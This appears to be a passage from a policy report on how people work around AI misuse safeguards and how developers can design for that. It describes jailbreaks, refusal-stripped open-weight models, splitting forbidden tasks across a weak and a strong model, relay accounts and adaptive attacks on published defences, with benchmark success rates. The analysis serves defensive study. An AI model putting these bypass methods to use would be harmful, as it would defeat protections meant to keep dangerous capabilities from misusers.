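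*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gave a similar warning about closed models that customers can fine-tune. Fine-tuning did weaken these models' safeguards, but most documented misuse since then has involved prompts, open-weight models and resold accounts. Attackers may have preferred these routes because providers control their fine-tuning services.

The watermark proof was a good guide to the form attacks would take. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) describes paraphrasing, by a language model, a translation tool or a person, as the most prominent attack on text watermarks. But a proof about what an attacker can do gives no estimate of how many people will try. For example, whoever made the fake picture of Senator McConnell left the watermark in.

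Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about the EU's threshold and an American one of 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden set by executive order. At the end of 2024 no known model had crossed the American threshold, so developers had little reason yet to avoid it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so developers no longer needed any of the listed techniques to avoid the American threshold.

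### Errors about timing

The danger of a model without refusals depends on what the model can do, so predicting how serious a countermove will be requires predicting AI's capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

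Other forecasts instead overestimated how fast AI would improve. A blogger's *AI 2027 Tracker* checks 53 predictions from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. The scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of a set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best model solved 74.5%. After a year, most of the capability predictions were running late, while those about security and governance were not.

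The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4%, cancelling roughly nine-tenths of the increase, if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. Nobody has been able to test this forecast. The safeguards in the scenario also included a requirement that frontier models be closed, and no such requirement exists.

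Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts.

### The export order that few expected

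The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline was a government's reply to a countermove, and such replies can be harder to predict than the countermoves. *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, also describes it as a first.

The legal tools already existed, though. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the January 2025 chip rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. According to Lawfare, the department had used such letters to block chip sales to China.

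A careful observer could therefore have predicted that the US government would eventually apply export controls to a model. It would have been much harder to foresee that this would happen three days after a launch, because of a bypass that an executive mentioned during a call about something else. A decision by a few officials can depend on who talks to whom, whereas the individual quirks of thousands of people facing the same filter largely cancel out, so a forecaster needs only to know what most of them want.

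The order has prompted new forecasts. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order shows other countries they need to develop their own AI or find other partners. This is plausible, but many governments were already investing in national AI, and the prediction gives no date or amount, so almost any later investment would seem to confirm it.

### A game in which the defender moves first

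Forecasters can often work out the form of a countermove by comparing an attacker's options. Game theorists usually model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker observes it and picks the best response. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the model's use at Los Angeles International Airport, where the ARMOR program helped plan security. The defender usually randomises, so an attacker who has watched the patrols knows how often guards check each place but not where they will be today.

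AI developers also move first, because people can try out a filter once it is running. The attacker then compares what each option is worth with what it costs. In this example the values are invented:

| Attacker's option | Worth | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak a frontier model | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Use a refusal-stripped open-weight model | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Use the same open-weight model for a task that needs frontier ability | 20 | 5 | 15 |

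For an ordinary task, the attacker chooses the open-weight model because its net value to them is 55, compared with 40 for the frontier model. Making the frontier model's filter twice as hard to beat wouldn't change that choice. The existing filter still helps, because if the effort of a jailbreak were below 45, the attacker would use the frontier model and do more damage.

If the task needs frontier ability, the open-weight model yields only 15, so the attacker tries to get past the filter instead. Strengthening the filter now helps, until a jailbreak costs more than 85 and the attacker switches to the weaker open-weight model.

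The options also affect each other. Suppose hosting sites deleted enough stripped models to raise the cost of getting one from 5 to 25. The net gain from using one for the ordinary task would fall to 35, and the attacker would go back to jailbreaking the frontier model.

Attackers can choose among several frontier models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every dangerous field tested cost $58, and that developing one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no attack that worked in every field and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures reflect the effort of searching with FAR.AI's own tools, not market prices. Still, an attacker who needs frontier ability would sensibly start with Grok, and strengthening Fable's filter would not affect that attacker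 unless Fable could do something Grok couldn't.

The value of an attack is harder to estimate. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) suggests a formula for attacks on software: profit per exploit, times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the flaw and exploiting it. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to exploit than one in a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers have mostly ignored unpopular software. If AI lowers the cost enough, the formula predicts that they will attack it too.

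People also don't compare their options perfectly. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) studies attackers who choose better options more often, but not always. A common formula for this kind of choice, applied to the ordinary task above, gives:

chance of attacking the filter = 1 / (1 + e^(λ × (55 − 40)))

The number λ measures how carefully the attacker chooses. With λ at 0.1, 18% of attackers still try to jailbreak the frontier model. If the developer raises the cost of a jailbreak from 60 to 80, the net gain falls to 20 and the share falls to 3%. A stronger filter therefore deters some careless attackers, even though it would not change the choice of a perfectly calculating one.

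The paper's simulations suggest that a defender can plan without knowing exactly how careful the attackers are. On an eight-node network, the planned defence scored −47.3 against a very erratic attacker, about −48.9 against a nearly perfect one, and −51.2 at its worst. A random defence scored −87.

In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the AI developer moves first and chooses when attackers and defenders each get a new model. Software defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit and can sometimes derive one from the patch. If both sides get the model on the same day, both speed up and defenders can end up worse off. Earlier access gives defenders a lead. Mozilla, for example, used an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the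 model's public release.

In this game, attackers stay one generation behind until the public release. Commey's model instead lets them find a substitute during the defenders' head start, which can make the head start worthless. Landolt and colleagues also took their estimates of what each model can do from a panel of language models. Their result therefore supports early access for defenders in principle but is a weak guide to how many weeks they need.

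### Tests in which the attacker adapts

A developer can also look for countermoves by paying someone to invent them. Many published defences have been tested only against a fixed list of old attacks, which mostly shows that they stop attacks that are already known. In an adaptive test, the attackers know how the defence works, design their attack around it and have plenty of computing power. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found near-zero success rates for attackers.

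An adaptive test shows whether a defence can fail, and often how. It is little help in predicting when criminals will find the same weakness, because they may be less skilled than the testers or have an easier option.

Testers also need to consider what attackers can do by combining models. Jones and colleagues asked for working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, was rarely capable enough, so neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. When Claude wrote a clean program and Llama added the flaw, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, a more permissive weak model, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help.

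*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) turned this threat into a standard test. The attacker uses a weak model that refuses nothing to split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions for a strong model with safeguards. The weak model then assembles an answer from the strong model's replies.

The test needed questions that weak models couldn't answer and safe models wouldn't. GPT-4.1 produced 4,800 candidates by rewriting questions from an existing test. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which three capable models agreed about the answer, then the 1,227 that Claude models refused, and finally those that weak models usually got wrong. That left 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity. These are the shares of the biology questions that attackers got right, including results that the researchers added later for GPT-5:

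| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Splitting the task helped most against GPT-5, the model most resistant to jailbreaks. GPT-5 answered 48% of the partial questions but almost none of the originals. Splitting offered little or no advantage against models that were easier to jailbreak. This fits the game described above, in which a stronger defence on one route pushes attackers to another.

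The percentages overstate what an attacker would learn. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would get a quarter of them right. The answer key came from agreement between models, not from experts. Making a weapon also takes much more than choosing correct answers.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a provider could detect these attacks. They scored detectors by how often they ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary safety classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

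A detector that kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and judged them together did better, scoring up to 0.86 on split tasks. Attackers could still cause many more false positives by mixing in harmless questions. The method also requires the provider to connect all of a user's requests, which relay services prevent. Anyone who uses this benchmark to predict real attacks should therefore test the two countermoves together.

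According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one more easily than they could from outside.

### Early signs in markets and forums

Tests show which countermoves are possible, and forums, prices and public records can show which ones people are starting to use. FAR.AI found that components of some of its successful jailbreaks were already on public forums and in code repositories, and that a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. A developer who had searched the same places could have tested them first.

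Demand for a workaround can also appear before the safeguard does. A website offered to remove Claude's watermark a year before the watermark existed, which gave Anthropic good reason to expect a market for removers but didn't show which tools would work.

A developer that wants a public jailbreaking forum closed, as Reddit's was, should weigh the benefit of deterring casual users against the loss of the warnings the forum provides.

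Companies and smugglers leave different traces. Megaspeed, for example, changed owners soon after a new chip rule. This proved nothing by itself, but officials could have taken it as a reason to watch the company before it bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

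## Designing safeguards that allow for countermoves

A developer that expects people to work around a safeguard can plan for it before launch, for instance by adding a second safeguard behind the first or by giving legitimate users an easier option than a bypass. Any such measure costs money or inconveniences someone.

### Layers that fail separately

Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 5% of harmful requests use a disguise that gets past all three, at least 5% get through, which is 50 times as many. A fourth filter with the same weakness would still let that 5% through.

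Layers are more likely to fail separately if they examine different things:

| Layer | What it examines | A countermove that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One request and its answer | Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts |
| Account monitoring | A customer's requests over weeks | Spreading requests over relay accounts |
| Identity check | Who opened the account | Using a stolen or borrowed account |
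| Screening of DNA orders | What someone tries to buy | Finding a supplier that doesn't screen |

Even these overlap, since a relay defeats account monitoring and identity checks together.

The way a developer connects the layers also affects how many harmful exchanges get through and how many harmless requests are blocked. In Anthropic's two-stage defence for Sonnet 4.5, the second classifier sees only exchanges that the first flags as suspicious, so any harmful exchange the first one misses gets past both. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful exchanges could together miss 19%. But a harmless request is blocked only if both classifiers wrongly flag it. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests independently, the pair blocks only 0.25%. The developer can therefore set the first classifier to flag more exchanges and rely on the second to clear the harmless ones. If any layer can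 block a request by itself, false positives add up instead, and three layers that each block 1% of harmless requests block almost 3% between them.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat most of the 12 defences they tested. This is a good reason not to rely on one layer, but it doesn't show how well several layers work together. A company may advertise five layers when one disguise beats them all. It could address this concern by testing the whole system, then repeating the test with one layer switched off at a time. If switching a layer off makes no difference, that layer adds nothing against that attack.

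### Finding and patching bypasses quickly

AISI's testers once broke a model's biological safeguards in 10 minutes because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. Patching publicly known jailbreaks would at least have made the testers look for a new one.

There is little published data on how fast developers patch. After withdrawing Fable 5, Anthropic took 19 days to bring it back with a classifier for Amazon's bypass, despite strong reasons to hurry. Refining the biology filter took it several weeks. People can share a jailbreak in minutes, so developers also need faster stopgaps, such as suspending accounts or sending a whole topic to a weaker model until the proper fix is ready.

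Stopgaps are crude, and hurried patches can be too. Fable's new cybersecurity classifier, for example, interrupted ordinary programming more often. A patch may also recognise only the wording that prompted it, as happened with ChatGPT in 2023. The developer should therefore test a patch on reworded attacks and harmless requests before releasing it.

### Vetted access to stronger models

Developers can also give trusted users capabilities they withhold from the public. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

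OpenAI set up increasing levels of access, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a published flaw in web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for the flaw. The same model wrote one for a verified defender to use in a controlled test, but would not run it against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, reserved for specialists such as professional penetration testers, also prepared the live test. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to refuse less rather than to be more capable.

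In August OpenAI reorganised the upper levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails, and Red adds a specialised model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model in the Red tier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

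Defenders have clearly gained from this access. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have patched both. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. It is harder to tell how many attacks the restrictions prevented, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with the same models.

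Anthropic has since tried to give customers a model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can steer the model. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product submit code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Although this reaches many more defenders, it doesn't suit researchers who need to question the model freely.

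### Privacy, exclusion and resale

Vetting requires people to identify themselves and usually to accept monitoring. A company called Persona runs Anthropic's ID and selfie checks, and Anthropic says it won't train models on the identity data, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also requires Anthropic to retain customers' data from vetted security work to detect misuse. For a security researcher, that data may include unpublished flaws in a client's systems. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention and plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. An independent researcher who objects to retention has less bargaining power than an organisation.

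Small firms and individuals also get less access. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's programme has three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized, and individuals can apply only for Defense. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that large companies depend on open-source projects whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. Price has become less of an obstacle, although maintainers still have to qualify for access. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens after the free credits, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists its successor at $40.

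Foreign organisations face an extra difficulty because governments influence who is approved. After the US lifted its export ban in June, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. Anthropic now reviews every new applicant for its Specialized tier with the US government. It also considers whether an applicant's own government could force the applicant to hand over access. That concern is reasonable, but it means a hospital with good security can be refused because of its country's laws. Anthropic says it wants to admit more organisations abroad.

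Resale becomes more tempting as vetted access becomes more valuable, since a relay could charge extra for an account with fewer filters. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking access. With 100 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With 1,000, it is about 63%. The 0.1% rate is invented, but the example illustrates the conflict between critics of exclusion, who want more organisations approved, and critics of resale, who want fewer.

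Anthropic's rules address theft better than deliberate resale. Members of the Defense tier must replace API keys with phishing-resistant logins by December 15, 2026, and until then their keys expire every seven days. An employee who wants to sell access can still log in properly, so Anthropic relies on monitoring and its power to withdraw access to deal with resale. It also requires separate approval before a member uses the model to serve customers. In the only arrangement it has opened so far, customers receive finished work, such as a report or patched code, and never prompt the model.

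### A lawful route for people who are blocked

Vetted access can also reduce demand for bypasses if blocked users know about it and get an answer quickly. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude's filter in the morning and getting Anthropic's approval that afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide within seven business days, which may be too slow for someone investigating a break-in, as Hugging Face was in July.

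The wording of a refusal also affects what users do next. OpenAI's notice for blocked cybersecurity requests suggests that users "try rephrasing" if the block seems wrong, then directs them to its access programme. This helps people who wrote an ambiguous question, but it also encourages honest users to rephrase blocked requests as attackers do, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart in the provider's records.

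Biologists have had fewer options than security professionals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic kept Fable closed to professional biology when it improved the filter in August, but has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards.

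A good lawful route probably keeps some people from using bypasses, but these companies have published no measurements of this effect. They could measure it by randomly varying the refusal notice and counting how many people then apply, rephrase or leave.

### Release in stages

Staged release gives a model to a small group before everyone else, so that defenders can prepare and the developer can test its safeguards. Nine weeks passed between the start of Glasswing and the public release of Fable 5. Axios reports that Anthropic had made wider access depend on building good enough safeguards. Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. OpenAI said in August that it was delaying its Astra model after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

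Nine weeks is short compared with the time it takes to fix software. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A flaw found at the end of Glasswing's first nine weeks might still have been unpatched when Fable came out. But if open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, as AISI estimated in July, a longer delay would increasingly hold back only people who obey the rules.

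Those outside the first group object that they face the same attackers with worse tools. Developers can reduce that harm by scanning widely used software on others' behalf, as Glasswing's members do for some open-source projects.

### Hardening the likely targets

An attacker can't exploit a patched flaw, no matter which model they use or how they got access to it. Hardening is therefore the only one of these measures that works equally well against jailbreaks, stolen accounts and models stripped of their refusals. It also works against attackers who don't use AI.

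The hard part is making the fixes and getting them installed. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, while many users take weeks to update. Until they do, network companies can block traffic that looks like an attempt to use the flaw. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits to help open-source projects find flaws and draft patches with AI, but volunteers may still have to check each one, and faster discovery gives them more to check.

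Defenders can patch fewer targets in biology than in software. DNA suppliers can screen orders and governments can prepare vaccines and treatments, but these measures take longer to put in place than a software update. Defenders can harden almost nothing against sexual deepfakes, because the target is a person whose photographs are already online.

### Tighter release or stronger public defences

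Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, favour tighter limits on releasing the most capable open-weight models. They propose that developers decide how open to make a model by testing its risks, and release the weights only if there is credible evidence that those risks are manageable. Their main reason is that release can't be undone. They concede that widespread catastrophic misuse had not happened by July 2025, but say that waiting for proof of harm could be a serious mistake.

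Supporters of openness can reply that this argument could be made indefinitely, because no clean record, however long, would count as evidence of safety. They can also point to the drawbacks of restriction. Özcan and colleagues themselves cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds the risk of displacement. On this view, money spent on keeping models away from people would do more good if spent on patching software and screening DNA orders, which will be necessary anyway once equivalent models spread.

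The two sides partly agree. Özcan and colleagues also want investment in public preparedness, and O’Shei welcomes a head start for defenders but doubts that it is enough. Which side has the stronger case depends on how quickly society can fix the weakness that a model exposes. Software flaws can often be fixed within months, so a short restriction followed by wide access makes sense if defenders use the time. Defences against a new pathogen could take years, and one successful attack could kill many people, so there is a stronger case for keeping the most dangerous biological capabilities restricted. That restriction works only while no other developer releases the same capabilities.

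### A safety case that models the attacker's effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could base one on what attackers do when a model refuses.

Testers first try to get harmful requests answered and record how long each one takes. The developer turns these records into effort curves and combines them into E(r), an estimate of the time an attacker needs to get r requests answered. Threat experts then judge how attackers would respond to that much effort. An "uplift model" uses these estimates to calculate the expected damage that the AI system contributes.

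A simplified example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers, and testers take 20 hours to find a bypass and another hour per answer, so E(50) is 70 hours. Experts expect 100 people a year to attempt an attack. Each has a 1% chance of success without the model and a 5% chance with it. The number of extra successful attacks is:

people who persist with the model × (5% − 1%)

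| Situation | People who persist | Gain in chance of success | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 4 points | 4.0 |
| Safeguards that take 70 hours to beat | 20 | 4 points | 0.8 |
| Someone publishes a bypass that takes 2 hours | 90 | 4 points | 3.6 |
| 70-hour safeguards, but an open-weight model already gives a 3% chance | 20 | 2 points | 0.4 |

The published bypass quickly removes most of the safeguards' benefit, so a developer could use the model to decide in advance how soon it must patch one. In the last row, the system adds less danger only because attackers have another tool, and the safeguards prevent 1.6 attacks instead of 3.2.

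The paper says that some of its assumptions are false but that all of them can be made conservative. A developer could, for example, assume that every attacker is as skilled as its best tester. The estimate of how many people give up after 70 hours rests on expert judgement, and it is harder to make conservative without assuming that nobody gives up. A safety case like this is most useful for comparing safeguards and noticing when conditions have changed, and its estimate of total harm deserves much less trust.

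### A worked example: a filter on dangerous biology questions

Suppose a developer is about to launch a model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. It plans to add a classifier that sends risky biology questions to a weaker model. Before launch, it lists who the filter will block and what they are likely to do:

| Who is blocked | Cheapest alternative | What the alternative gives them | What the developer stops seeing |
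|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and students, by mistake | The weaker model's answer | Nearly everything they need | Little, unless they change provider |
| Professional biologists | Vetted access, or an open-weight model if approval is slow | Full help if approved, weaker help otherwise | Which legitimate work the filter obstructs |
| Hobbyists testing the filter | A shared jailbreak | A few forbidden answers | New techniques, once they move to private groups |
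| Novices who intend harm | A refusal-stripped open-weight model | Some help, with errors they may not notice | Everything they ask |
| Skilled attackers | Splitting the task across several accounts | Much of the model's ability, after more work | The connection between their requests |

The table suggests some changes to the design. Biologists need a quick decision on access, or the developer will lose their business and stop hearing their complaints. A stricter filter will do little about novices who have already left. To counter skilled attackers, the developer should add monitoring across accounts and ask DNA suppliers to watch for suspicious orders.

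Next, it measures how well the filter works. Volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks with the unfiltered model, with the filtered model and with the best refusal-stripped open-weight model. Those using the filtered model may try to get around the filter. Suppose volunteers succeed 60% of the time with the unfiltered model, 25% with the filtered model and 20% with the open-weight model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines misuse uplift as a strong model's advantage over a weak model that refuses nothing. Here the uplift would be 40 points without the filter and 5 with it, so the filter would remove seven-eighths of the advantage.

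The developer also has biologists review a random sample of blocked requests, times its decisions on vetted access, and records how long testers and the public take to find a bypass. It chooses its responses before seeing any results, so that commercial pressure can't move the thresholds later:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Uplift with the filter rises above 10 points | Tighten the filter on the topics responsible and repeat the trial |
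| A public bypass still works after a week | Send all advanced biology to the weaker model until a patch passes testing |
| Reviewers judge over 95% of blocked requests on a topic harmless, and unblocking it doesn't raise uplift | Loosen the filter on that topic |
| Uplift with the filter stays above 20 points after two attempts to fix it | Withdraw the model from general use |
| Uplift without the filter falls below 5 points in two trials | Withdraw the filter, after an outside body has checked the results |

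The last rule would apply if open-weight models caught up. The outside check matters because a company that wants fewer complaints has an incentive to conclude that its filter is no longer needed.

Small trials can't support that decision. If the true success rates were 60% and 55%, a trial with 100 people in each group would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 1,200 people per group. A developer that can't run a trial of that size should keep the filter until it has better evidence.
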